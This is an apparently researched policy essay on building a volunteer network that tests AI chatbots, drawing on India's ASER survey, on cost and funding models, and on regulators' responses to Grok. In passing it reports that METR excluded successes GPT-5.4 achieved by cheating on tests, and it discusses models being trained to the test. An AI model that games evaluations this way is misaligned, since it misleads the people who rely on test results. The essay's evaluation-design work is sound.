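Before publishing, the network should send the developer the facts it plans to report: the product, dates, settings, number of probes and number of failures. The developer can point out mistakes but can't edit the conclusions, as Anthropic could when METR wrote its summary for a system card. The network should then publish the developer's reply in full, with its answer to each point.

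This step catches problems that outsiders can't see, such as an update halfway through the round. It also lets the report include legitimate objections. OpenAI complained that the Center for Countering Digital Hate had tested the API, and an older version of GPT-5. Those complaints would have been more useful to readers in the report than in the coverage afterwards.

The network should finish testing before it contacts the developer, who could otherwise fix the failing examples before testing ends. It should then give the developer a short deadline to reply, perhaps two weeks, because the result could go out of date while the network waits. If the developer doesn't answer, the network notes this and publishes anyway.

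The developer will reasonably want to see the failed answers, but these reveal the prompts. The network should therefore show the developer all the transcripts, good and bad, for only the third of the prompts that it is about to replace anyway. If it instead showed every failure and then retired those prompts, the remaining ones would be easier, and the failure rate would fall in the next round even if the product hadn't changed. But if a failure could hurt someone now, the network should report it immediately, even though that means losing the prompt.

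Canada's contribution to the same international effort, the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, comes close to this idea but does not include a right for developers to comment before publication. It distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers, who may need detailed findings to fix a weakness.

### Publishing the margin of error

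The Canadian authors want almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval, the range of scores that similar questions might plausibly have produced. In their example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval of 74–89%. The Wilson formula gives this range:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of independent probes after allowing for repeated prompts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula suits safety tests because it still works when failures are rare. One failure in 600 probes gives a range of 0.03% to 0.94%, whereas the simpler textbook formula puts the lower end below zero.

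Readers often compare two products by checking whether their intervals overlap. The Canadian paper uses this check to warn that a score of 87 may be no better than one of 83. The warning is right in that case, but the check can also miss real differences. Suppose one chatbot fails on 18 of 600 probes and another fails on 33 of 600. Their intervals (1.9–4.7% and 3.9–7.6%) overlap, but a gap this large would be unlikely if the two were equally safe (*z* ≈ 2.1). A network that compares products should therefore publish an interval for the difference itself, which here is about 0.2 to 4.8 percentage points.

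ASER was slow to make its own uncertainty easy to see. When Johnson and Parrado studied it, they found no published standard errors and did not have the individual records, so they had to estimate the sampling error themselves. They combined ASER's sampling design with a figure for the similarity between neighbours, 0.18, from another survey. For a skill that half of children have, this gives a variance of

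(1 + 19 × 0.18) × 0.25/600 ≈ 0.0018.

ASER Centre's own technical paper had reported about 0.0016. Outsiders could get this close to that figure only because the Centre had published its sampling method. Its 2024 report has a chapter on precision.

### Releasing data and refusing to rank

ASER Centre publishes state and national results, puts district estimates on its website, and gives the full datasets to researchers who ask. It withholds the names of people and villages. India's official survey, by contrast, kept even its questions secret.

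An AI testing network has fewer personal details to protect and could release more data without waiting for requests. For each probe, it could publish the topic, language, account type, date, product label, both scorers' verdicts and the final decision. It would replace the wording of live prompts with codes and add the transcripts once it retired the prompts. Anyone could recalculate the failure rate immediately and judge the prompts about three months later.

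A developer could still use those retired prompts to train for the test. The Canadian authors point out that published questions can be used to generate many similar ones, so they think evaluators may need to withhold a large proportion. They also suggest using the withheld questions as a control. If a model does much better on published questions than on comparable unpublished ones, it has probably learned the test. A network could keep some prompts permanently private for this purpose and let a university inspect them in confidence.

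ASER Centre declines to rank states because the order depends on the measure. One state may do better than others in the first two grades and worse in grades 7 and 8. Similarly, when public broadcasters tested AI assistants, Gemini had the most problems overall but the lowest rate of factual errors. Chance can also reverse an order. If two chatbots have true failure rates of 3% and 4%, and a network sends each 600 independent probes, the worse one will get the better score about one time in six. The network doesn't have to publish a ranking, although newspapers will make their own from its data.

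### Correcting mistakes

ASER Centre does much of its correcting before publication. It sends staff from another state to recheck at least four villages in selected districts. If volunteers surveyed one badly, the staff recheck four more, and another bad survey leads to further checks or a new survey of the whole district. When nobody can redo a village's bad survey, ASER Centre drops the district's data.

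An organiser could abuse a rule for excluding volunteers' work to remove unwelcome results. ASER's recheckers look at whether the volunteers chose the right households and actually tested the children, which is a much safer basis for exclusion than surprising scores. A network should likewise exclude a volunteer's work only for faults in how she did it, such as missing transcripts. It should publish the number of exclusions, the reasons, and the failure rate with the excluded answers put back.

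Some published reports will contain mistakes. The network should provide an address for complaints, keep a dated list of corrections, put a version number on every report and leave old versions online. Otherwise, a journalist who quoted a figure of 5% in March can't tell why the page shows 4% in June.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems, some by developers and some by outsiders. Only five offered the public a way to send feedback and corrections, and none specified what would make its findings out of date. A testing network could reasonably treat its findings as out of date when a new model is released or the results of its daily probes change suddenly. The report should then carry a notice that it describes an earlier version.

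### When the state supplies the testers

ASER's independence rests on procedures like these because government institutions take part in the survey. Its 614 partner organisations in 2024 included government teacher-training colleges, and between 170 and 260 such colleges have taken part in every national round of the basic survey over the past decade. ASER Centre values them because their students come from all over the district, speak the local dialects and often have experience with children, and because villagers tend to respect teachers.

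Many of these students will later work in the government schools whose pupils they are testing, so they might prefer good results. But they don't choose the villages or write the test, and ASER Centre expects its partners to help redo unsatisfactory work. It also publishes the full list of partners, so a sceptical researcher could compare districts surveyed by government colleges with those surveyed by charities.

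An AI network would face a similar problem with computer science students, who may be its keenest volunteers but also hope for jobs at the companies they are testing. If the network excluded them, it would lose useful people and still have campaigners who dislike those companies. It could instead publish how many volunteers have ties to the companies, hide the product's name from scorers, and have people without ties rescore a random sample. Conflicts of interest from funding are harder to manage this way because they also affect the organisers.

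### What evaluators and developers expect

Staufer and colleagues propose publishing an "audit card" with each evaluation. The card records who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. It also gives the justification for the method, along with its assumptions and limits. Of the 20 reports they examined, three covered the selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts, and even those mostly described people hired to provide a human comparison. Seven specified the evaluators' access or resources. The researchers scored disclosure, not quality, so a report that disclosed and justified having no review would get full marks for that item.

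| Guidance | Most useful advice for a network | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AAIMES Network, best practice | Approve the plan and draft report first; keep full logs, including those of AI judges | Tests of safeguards and of how often a model misbehaves |
| AAIMES Network, Canadian post | Publish intervals and conflicts of interest; give different audiences different detail | How much test material to withhold |
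| Staufer and colleagues | Explain who the evaluators are and when the findings expire | How to check that the disclosures are true |
| OpenAI | State the exact claim, the set-up and the checks for distorted results | Tests of how often a model misbehaves |

A volunteer network would mainly measure how often a product misbehaves, and two of these documents explicitly exclude that kind of measurement from their scope. The network can borrow their rules on planning and disclosure, but it can't claim to follow an established standard for its kind of test.

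Professional evaluators also lack shared standards. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, based on interviews with them, found no agreed definitions of independence or conflict of interest. Shea Brown, who runs an AI auditing firm, calls the field "the Wild West", with no firm standards for what counts as sufficient testing.

Developers agree that standards are missing. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that outside evaluators' methods vary in quality and are hard to compare, and recommends giving evaluators only the minimum information they need. It also reports that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often find errors in the original tests, biased scoring, or results that depend on small changes of wording. Poor methods are therefore as much a reason to check developers' tests as to doubt outsiders' tests.

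OpenAI's main objection is that weak test set-ups give misleading results, and it calls an avoidably weak one "a measurement failure". Much of what a model can do depends on its "harness", the surrounding software that gives it tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry. In one set of hacking tests by the UK's AISI, letting models process ten times as much text improved their results by up to 59%. A set-up can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six hours when METR excluded successes the model achieved by cheating.

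OpenAI's objection is right for tests of what a model can do, but a network that measures only what ordinary users get should test the ordinary app. The objection still applies fully if the network sends 600 polite requests, finds no failures and announces that the product is safe. The Frontier Model Forum notes that tests of widely used models should consider what unsophisticated users can achieve by persisting. A network could add a separate set of probes in which volunteers ask again after a refusal, or state clearly that it tested only first requests.

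### Amateurs, campaigners and training for the test

Amateurs make mistakes, and even ASER's rechecks don't seem to catch all of them. But its volunteers came much closer to a professional survey's state averages than the official survey did. In an AI network, critics can also use the saved transcripts to rescore the answers and show exactly where the volunteers went wrong. Amateur error remains a strong objection for claims that require expertise to score, such as those about medical advice, and a network without experts should avoid them.

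Another objection is that campaigners choose the prompts that suit them. Pre-registration doesn't prevent this, because they can register an unfair set of prompts. ASER faced a similar suspicion because its parent charity, Pratham, runs programmes for children who have fallen behind and could seem to benefit from bad results. According to World Education Blog's *Why are citizen led learning assessments not having an impact* (2015), the 2011 ASER report made this accusation harder to sustain by citing several other assessments that also found poor learning.

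A network should publish other people's results beside its own, including the developer's, especially when they disagree. It can also label each prompt by origin and report separate failure rates for prompts from campaign groups, public chat logs and user diaries. If a chatbot fails on 12% of the campaigners' prompts and 2% of the rest, readers will see how much the overall failure rate depends on who wrote the prompts. No statistical method can make the choice of topics neutral. Somebody has to decide that self-harm deserves more prompts than tax advice, and the network should give its reasons.

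The third objection is that open methods let developers train for the test. If a developer reads that volunteers check for helpline numbers and makes its chatbot provide them reliably, users benefit. The danger is that a chatbot learns to recognise the network's style and improves only on its tests. Withholding the live prompts makes this harder, but readers then have to take them partly on trust for three months, until the network retires them. That is a long wait when an accusation is serious enough to damage a company, so the network should have an outsider inspect the prompts before it publishes.

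### A checklist for readers

These questions apply to a developer's system card as well as to a volunteer network's report. A bad answer to any of the first four is enough reason not to rely on the headline finding.

1. Which product did the testers use, on what dates, and through the app or the API? A result for one may not hold for the other.
2. What did the developer actually promise? The testers should quote the promise and explain anything they added to make it testable.
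3. Did the testers fix the prompts, the scoring rule and the pass mark beforehand, and can anyone verify this?
4. Who wrote or selected the prompts, and do they resemble what people ask or what an attacker would try?
5. How many different prompts were there? Ten thousand answers to 20 prompts are mostly repetition.
6. How wide is the margin of error, and would the headline still be true at the less dramatic end?
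7. Who scored the answers, did they know which product they were scoring, and how often did they agree?
8. Who organised and paid for the test, and what would they gain from a bad result or a good one?
9. What did the developer reply? "The testers used an old version" is something a reader can check, while "the study is flawed" is not.
10. Could a stranger recalculate the main figure from the published data?
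11. Has the product changed since, and did the testers specify when their result would expire?

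## What a network costs and who can pay

ASER's volunteers test children for about 200 rupees each, according to ASER Centre. That is about $2.15 at the 3 December 2026 exchange rate of 92.97 rupees to the dollar, reported in Nagaland Post's *Rupee falls 2 paise to close at 92.97 against US dollar* (2026). A round that tests 700,000 children costs about 140 million rupees, or $1.5 million.

ASER Centre also puts the cost of surveying one district at 150,000 rupees. For 605 districts, that comes to 91 million rupees, about a third less. ASER Centre does not explain the gap, but the district figure may leave out central costs, such as designing the test and training state staff.

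### Why ASER is cheap

Most of the saving comes from labour. About 30,000 volunteers donate their time, and ASER Centre pays only for their travel and food. Local partners find the volunteers, so ASER Centre doesn't pay for recruitment. Because the test takes less than ten minutes, two people can cover a village's 20 households in two days and still visit the school.

The 200 rupees don't include the value of the volunteers' time. Two volunteers working for two days in each of 17,997 villages put in about 72,000 days of fieldwork, and training 30,000 people for two or three days each took another 60,000 to 90,000. If ASER Centre paid everyone 500 rupees a day (an arbitrary wage), the survey would cost another 66 to 81 million rupees. The cost per child would rise to about 300 rupees, or a little over $3.

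*How Much is Learning Measurement Worth?* (Wagner, Babson and Murphy, 2011) mentions other costs that are easy to miss: staff on loan from a ministry, the use of buildings and computers, and whatever else people could have done with the time. ASER's partners probably carry some of these costs, especially the government colleges that supply trainee teachers.

Publicizing a survey's results also costs money, and a survey can look cheap partly because nobody has paid for this follow-up work. *Evaluating Citizen-Led Assessments of Learning*, an evaluation of several such assessments by the nonprofit Results for Development, reports that ASER's and Uwezo's district partners lacked the resources to spread the findings systematically.

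Even so, ASER costs far less than most school assessments. Wagner and colleagues collected the costs of 13 assessments, mostly in Latin America and Africa. The average was about $42 per learner, with a range from about $8 for a national test in Uruguay to $171 for Chile's part in PISA, the OECD's international comparison of 15-year-olds.

A simple test can still be expensive. The Early Grade Reading Assessment, which is also short and oral, cost about as much per child as the big international studies, partly because its surveys were small. The one in Liberia tested 3,770 children. Chile's national test cost $2.8 million but covered about 300,000 pupils, so it cost about $9 per pupil.

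The comparison somewhat favors ASER, because the more expensive tests measure much more than basic reading and arithmetic, and wages in rural India are low. But the other figures are more than 15 years old, and inflation would have raised them since.

### A budget for 6,000 probes

In Wagner and colleagues' sample, giving the test took half the budget on average, while processing and analysis took 13%. An AI testing network would spend more on analysis than on giving the test, because sending a probe takes a few minutes and no travel, but somebody then has to read the answer. ASER has no separate scoring cost because its volunteers score children while listening to them.

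Suppose a network sends 600 probes to each of five chatbots in each of two languages, or 6,000 in all. If the scoring guide lets a person judge an answer in five minutes, and two people score each one, the work takes 1,000 hours. If one person instead checks every fact in an answer, as the broadcasters' journalists did, it might take three hours per answer, or 18,000 hours in all. At $20 an hour, quick scoring costs $20,000, or $3.33 per probe, and detailed checking costs $360,000, or $60 per probe.

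The network also has costs beyond scoring. The prices below are assumptions, which organisers should replace with local quotes. The table compares a single round with a year of monthly rounds in which the network replaces a third of its prompts each round.

| Cost | Assumption | One round | Twelve monthly rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Two staff at $70,000 a year, for three months or twelve | $35,000 | $140,000 |
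| Accounts | 100 paid subscriptions at $20 a month | $2,000 | $24,000 |
| Writing and translating prompts | 600 prompts at $15, then 200 new ones a month | $9,000 | $42,000 |
| Legal advice | Two countries | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| **Total before scoring** | | **$61,000** | **$231,000** |
| **Total with quick scoring** | Five minutes, two scorers | **$81,000** | **$471,000** |
| **Total with detailed checking** | Three hours, one scorer | **$421,000** | **$4,551,000** |

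This budget relies on unpaid volunteers to send the probes. If 200 volunteers each send 30 probes per round, at four minutes per probe, each gives two hours. Paying them $20 an hour would add $8,000 per round.

With quick scoring, a single round costs $13.50 per probe, about six times what ASER spends per child, and three-quarters of that goes on things other than scoring. Running monthly rounds for a year lowers this to about $6.50 per probe, because staff and lawyers cost less per round. Repetition hardly lowers the cost of detailed checking, which is still about $63 per probe over the year because each new answer takes another three hours to check.

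Scoring time therefore determines whether a network is cheap. Over a year, detailed checking makes the whole project almost ten times as expensive. Cutting legal advice or subscriptions would save very little, so organisers should first look for claims that people can score in minutes.

The cost also depends on the hourly rate. The network couldn't hire a doctor to judge advice about medicines for $20 an hour. If it needed clinicians at $100 an hour, even quick scoring would cost $100,000 a round.

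A network can still afford detailed checking if it checks fewer answers. Checking 400 answers at three hours each would cost $24,000, not much more than quick scoring for all 6,000. If each answer came from a different prompt, the margin of error would be at most 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to measure problems as common as those the broadcasters found in news answers, but too imprecise to check a claimed rate of 1%.

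For comparison, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes outside audits of AI companies, was seeking $13 million in January 2026 to cover 14 staff for two years (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). That is about $460,000 per employee per year, nearly the whole annual budget of the quick-scoring network. AVERI doesn't carry out audits itself, so the money would not pay for any testing. The UK's AISI, which does test models, has £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues.

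### Who might pay

A network needs years of funding, because baseline results lose much of their value if testing stops. The money also has to come from people who won't mind what the results show.

| Source | Stability | Independence | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Grants end and priorities change | Good, unless the donor has a stake in AI | Enough for a network, sometimes many times over |
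| Government grants | Depends on budgets and elections | Good, unless the government is promoting its own AI industry | Potentially the largest |
| Staff from member organisations | Lasts while members find the work useful | Depends on the members' own interests | Limited by how many hours members can spare |
| A fund pooled by AI companies | Poor if companies can leave, better if they must pay | Depends on who controls the fund | Far more than a network needs |
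| Fees from the companies tested | Lasts while the companies want the service | Weakest | Potentially large |

Foundations have long supported citizen-led assessment. The American Hewlett Foundation funded it as a central part of its programme for education in developing countries, and also paid for the R4D evaluation, which covered ASER, Uwezo and surveys in Mali and Senegal. The foundation concluded that the surveys gave reliable estimates "at a fraction of the cost of other assessments" but had not led to widespread, effective action on learning.

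Several of these surveys have lasted. ASER was still reaching nearly every rural district of India in 2024, and by then the PAL Network had members in 17 countries. ASER Centre raises money from foundations, development agencies, companies and individuals, so losing one donor need not end the survey. A new network will probably have to start with one or two large grants, but it should look for other donors while those grants last.

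Some AI research groups rely heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* itemises donations of $70,000 or more to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and tests models. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, has given nearly $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Its total is more than 95% of the donations for which Epoch AI lists an amount. Coefficient Giving also supports AVERI, so a change in its priorities could hurt several organisations at once.

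Governments can also pay without running the tests. In 2015, when ASER skipped its national survey, it still surveyed Punjab and Maharashtra at their state governments' request. In Pakistan, the national statistics bureau agreed to help the local ASER produce a nationally representative sample for 2025 (Saeed 2025, *Citizen-Led Assessments in Pakistan*). The UN Statistical Commission had adopted a framework that March urging national statistics offices to work with citizens who collect data. Organisers can cite the framework when they ask for public money, but it doesn't entitle them to any.

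Public money creates less of a conflict of interest for an AI testing network than for a school survey. A ministry that pays for tests of its own schools may want good results, whereas most governments don't run the chatbots that a network would test. But a government might want its country's AI companies to look safe, or it might have bought their products for its own offices. A grant committed several years in advance would make it harder for the government to punish the network for one report.

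Donated staff time is easy to overlook because no money changes hands. Journalists scored 2,709 answers in the broadcasters' test. If each answer had taken three hours, their work would have been worth about $160,000 at $20 an hour. Universities, consumer groups and libraries could also lend staff. The network would then need less cash, but a member with a busy month or a new director might withdraw its staff at short notice. A network should include donated hours in its published accounts, or other organisers will underestimate what it costs to copy the method.

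### A fund that AI companies pay into

There is a good case for making AI companies pay for testing, because they create the need for it and have much more money than the other possible funders. The difficulty is stopping them from influencing the results. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors, so that no company could hire its own.

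Each company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie put leading companies' capital spending at $19–100 billion each, so each would contribute about $10–50 million. The quick-scoring network could run for a year on about 5% of the smallest contribution. Payments would rise as companies spent more on AI.

Under the proposal, an independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and set standards for assessors and their methods. Assessors would have to move to a different company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference. Companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

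Koivula and Tlaie designed this fund for professional assessors, and a volunteer network might not qualify. They suggest requiring assessors to have strong internal security and a record of attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. The fund would need a separate category for groups that test only public products. It would also have to keep the network's testing dates and accounts secret from the companies that finance it.

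Capital spending may be the wrong basis for the payments. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company has little capital spending, even if it trains very powerful models. Counting what developers spend on rented computing would fix this, as long as the fund didn't charge the developer and the cloud company for the same machines.

A more serious problem is that companies could refuse to join, or could leave after a bad report. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the initial money. That might get the fund started quickly, but it would give the industry a lot of influence over the rules. Companies could reduce this influence by committing to several years of payments in advance, and a legal duty to contribute would reduce it further.

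Brundage and colleagues consider similar levies, along with payments from insurers, regulators and businesses that use AI. They find insurers promising because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. AVERI's donors already include a specialist AI insurer, the AI Underwriting Company. But Brundage and colleagues found little evidence about which arrangement works best, and recommend more research instead of choosing one.

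Direct fees have a much worse record. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron, from which it also earned millions in consulting fees. A testing network would have another problem, because a company that ordered a test would know it was coming.

### What today's evaluators accept

Organisations that test AI disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR is funded mainly by donations, and it names many of its donors. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't accept donations from employees of leading AI companies or donations made at their direction.

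METR's rule on donations from AI company employees used to be looser. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to these donations, but not from senior decision-makers, and only if they made up less than half of its funding. AVERI still takes money from employees who are not executives. Its founder, Miles Brundage, told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. They may well be sincere, but many AI company employees own shares that would lose value if an evaluator damaged their company's reputation.

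Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), by contrast, says that Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate, on the grounds that evaluators should be paid fairly. Apollo won't accept payment that depends on the outcome, or grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Employees with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. These rules remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an evaluator may still hope for another contract from the same company.

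Epoch AI combines donations with paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and others. When it considers a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It charges at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors don't subsidise companies. Epoch AI also discloses that it invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares. A testing network should avoid such investments, because a damaging report could reduce the value of its savings.

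Refusing cash doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR uses significant free access to companies' models, and Barnes counted this among METR's conflicting incentives. Brundage and colleagues likewise warn that evaluators may soften their criticism to keep their access to future models. A volunteer network can avoid this conflict cheaply by buying ordinary subscriptions, which cost $24,000 a year in the budget above.

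A network could reasonably refuse money from developers, as METR does, and also limit any one donor's share, perhaps to a quarter once the network is established. It should publish the amounts as well as the names, since readers can't tell from a list of 20 donors whether one of them pays for nearly everything. A reserve worth a year's spending would let it lose a donor without interrupting its monthly results.

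### Unpaid work

ASER Centre uses volunteers both to save money and to get ordinary people to notice whether children are learning, which is one of the survey's main aims. Hired professionals would do less for that aim. Volunteers learn how to carry out a survey, and trainee teachers among them see how widely children's abilities vary. But R4D found only limited, anecdotal evidence that taking part in the surveys led to awareness or action in communities.

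Volunteers in an AI network could learn to judge chatbots' answers more critically, and students could gain research experience. But some people will object that they are doing free quality control for some of the richest companies in the world. A developer that fixes the problems volunteers find gets free work that it would otherwise have had to pay for. The objection is strongest for scoring, which is repetitive, takes many hours and can be upsetting, so the budget pays the scorers and asks volunteers for only two hours a round.

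Paying scorers should also help a network keep them. Saeed describes ASER Pakistan's volunteer base as "vast but transient", and considers this a threat to its consistency and long-term growth. In India, volunteers spend about as much time in training as on fieldwork, and every newcomer has to be trained. An AI-testing network can fairly easily replace people who send probes, but losing an experienced scorer is a bigger problem because a new one may be stricter or more lenient.

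Someone with two jobs, an expensive mobile connection or small children is also less likely to volunteer for unpaid work than a student with a laptop. This matters less for ASER's sample, because its volunteers test other people's children in villages that ASER Centre has chosen. Volunteers in an AI network test the product on their own accounts, in their own languages and locations. If nobody volunteers from a poor region where people use the free app in a minority language, the network won't find out how the product behaves there.

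The network should reimburse subscriptions and mobile data, and pay people who could not otherwise take part. Paying 50 of the 200 volunteers $20 an hour for their two hours would cost $2,000 a round. The rate should be the same whatever the chatbot answers, so that nobody earns more by finding failures.

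## Whether published results change what developers do

Citizen-led assessments measure what children learn, but their organisers also expected parents and officials who saw poor results to do something about them. Researchers in Kenya have tested that expectation, and an AI testing network would depend on a similar one.

### Parents who heard the results

When Uwezo's volunteers finish testing a child, they are supposed to tell the parents immediately how she did and leave material suggesting ways to help. Twaweza, which runs Uwezo, commissioned three American academics, Evan Lieberman, Daniel Posner and Lily Tsai, to find out whether this led parents to act. Carlitz and Lipovsek summarise the results in *Citizen-led assessments and their effects on parents' behavior*.

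The first study, in mid-2011, covered 550 households in 26 Kenyan villages. It compared parents whose children Uwezo had tested, other parents in the same villages, and parents in similar villages that Uwezo had not visited. About three months after the tests, the parents of tested children were no more likely than the others to attend meetings about education, approach officials, help with homework or consider another school.

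The second study used data on 87,265 households in 4,371 villages to compare villages that Uwezo had tested in both 2012 and 2013 with villages it first reached in 2013. People in the villages tested in both years were twice as likely to report that Uwezo had helped local education, and more parents and head teachers there said the results had helped them make new decisions. But the outcomes they credited to Uwezo had not changed. Parents attached no more importance to education, neither parents nor head teachers did more to improve learning, and pupils and teachers did not attend more regularly.

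These answers came from Uwezo's own survey, so some people may have answered out of politeness. An AI network should therefore be wary of measuring its influence by asking officials or developers whether they found its reports useful.

Lieberman and colleagues explain the lack of action by setting out a chain of conditions for information to lead people to act, including that the information is new and that people care about it, feel responsible for acting, know what to do and expect it to work. Several of these conditions failed in Kenya. Of the parents who remembered their child's result, 60% had expected roughly that score. Only 6% thought parents were most responsible for making sure teachers came to school and taught, and 72% said they would not know how to deal with a problem at the school or how to find out. Local people also had little influence over funding, equipment or the allocation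 of teachers.

The feedback was often poor too. Most of the parents researchers visited in 2013 said Uwezo had given them little or no information, and others remembered only remarks such as "Your child is doing very well". Uwezo gives every child a second-grade test, so a twelve-year-old could pass while years behind, and her result might have reassured her parents. In the first study, volunteers tested an average of 12 households per village instead of the intended 20. A typical village has about 100 households, so most families may never have heard any results.

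The studies had limits. A sample of 550 households could have missed a small effect. Three months may have been too soon for parents to change their habits, or too late to catch a brief reaction. Attendance at parents' meetings was a bad measure of activism, because head teachers used the meetings to press parents for contributions. The researchers doubt that these problems hid a real effect, and the much larger second study did not find one either. But because both studies compared villages with one another, neither would have detected it if newspaper and radio coverage of Uwezo's national results had influenced parents everywhere.

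A trial in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh suggests that people need something specific to do about test results, not just the results themselves. Banerjee and colleagues (2010) studied villages where people heard the results of ASER-style tests at public meetings. The villagers became more aware of the state of education, but they did not get more involved with the schools, and their children learned no more than before. Learning improved only where the organisers also trained volunteers to run after-school reading camps, which let people act without waiting for the school.

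Someone who reads that a chatbot gives harmful answers to 5% of questions about self-harm is in much the same position as the Kenyan parents, because she can't change its filters. Parents who could afford it moved their children to private schools, and she can switch to another chatbot much more easily. But one departing customer puts little pressure on a large company, so a testing network needs an audience with more power over developers.

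### Governments that heard the results

The surveys had more influence on national debate. R4D's *Bringing Learning to Light* (2015) reports on an evaluation that ran from May 2013 to November 2014. It lists national awareness of poor learning among the main successes of ASER and Uwezo, but reports only sporadic evidence of any effect in districts. Some charities also adopted the tests for their own teaching programmes. This part of the evaluation had no comparison group, so it relies on what people and documents attributed to the surveys.

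In *Expanding citizen voice in education systems accountability*, Aslam, Saeed and other supporters of the surveys list policies that followed them. India's government put more money into "learning enhancement" programmes and ran its own learning assessment. Kenya's education plan cited Uwezo in its strategy for early reading and mathematics, and the East African Legislative Assembly called for higher standards and more investment in response to Uwezo's 2014 findings. Two of the four authors worked for the Hewlett Foundation, which paid for many of the surveys, and another worked for ASER Pakistan. The Kenyan and East African examples are the most convincing because the officials themselves referred to the results.

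The Indian government may already have known what ASER reported. The Center for Global Development's *Schooling Ain't Learning, and Learning Assessments (Alone) Ain't Reform* (2015) quotes a senior education official who told R4D that "Government always knew that learning levels are poor in public schools." ASER could still have made the problem harder to ignore, even if it told officials nothing new.

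Learning did not necessarily improve when policymakers paid attention to it. Between 2006 and 2012, scores on the ASER survey fell in more Indian states than they rose in. They might have fallen further without the survey, and part of the change was noise. But the official ratings in Madhya Pradesh also failed to improve learning, so the Indian evidence gives little reason to expect that measuring a problem will fix it.

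Aslam and colleagues use the World Bank's distinction between two ways citizens can hold a service to account: the "short route" of pressing its providers directly, and the "long route" of pressing politicians, who then press the providers. Citizen-led assessments seem to have worked better by the long route, so an AI testing network should probably concentrate on bodies that can compel or pay a developer to change.

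### Regulators

Outsiders' findings can help start a regulator's investigation. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026, after what its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) calls "widespread reports" about Grok. Ofcom then gathered its own evidence. It sent X legally binding requests for information and, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok using Ofcom's own accounts and devices.

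Even a good outside test may concern something Ofcom can't regulate. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that Britain's Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that interacts only with its user, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography. Ofcom also could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service, and X's January announcement had not covered that service either. A network should check whether a regulator has power over a behaviour before using a round of probes to gather evidence for that regulator.

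Ofcom is now doing similar testing. Its *Transparency notice* (2026) describes a study of ChatGPT, Grok and other chatbots in which researchers use accounts for fictional adults and 13-to-17-year-olds and follow a fixed protocol. Ofcom expects to publish the findings shortly after the end of 2026. A regulator is better placed than volunteers to use false ages, so a network could leave that work to Ofcom.

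In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. One also classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Outside tests of a platform's chatbot could be useful evidence against such a self-assessment, especially one that omits the chatbot.

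Enforcement is slow, though. The European Commission opened its Grok investigation in January and had not finished by early December. It took from April 2024 to December 2026 to reach preliminary findings in a case about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Meta can still respond before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. A chatbot will have changed many times in such a period. The network's dated transcripts may be more useful to a regulator than a new test, because nobody can test the old product anymore.

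An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools also began to apply in December. Vergnolle questions whether new rules are the answer when authorities have not vigorously enforced the existing ones.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models offers volunteers less. It calls on the companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, relevant information and enough time. Charnock and colleagues complain that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice. They match its wording to their three levels of access, all of which go deeper than a subscription allows. A network could still use its results to suggest where evaluators with deeper access should look.

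The American arrangement also focuses on testing before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, when volunteers cannot yet use them. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework, so outsiders could not compare their results with the government's.

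### Courts and consumer law

American state consumer law is a much better fit because it deals with whether a company misled its customers. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that the lawsuits Virginia and Oregon filed over Grok on 23 November both draw heavily on journalists' investigations. Virginia argues that X's January statements about its new restrictions were "false, deceptive or misleading", and that people could still create sexualized images through the separate app and website. Journalists had found this gap within days of the announcement. In March, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Baltimore was suing xAI under the city's own consumer law for promoting Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people.

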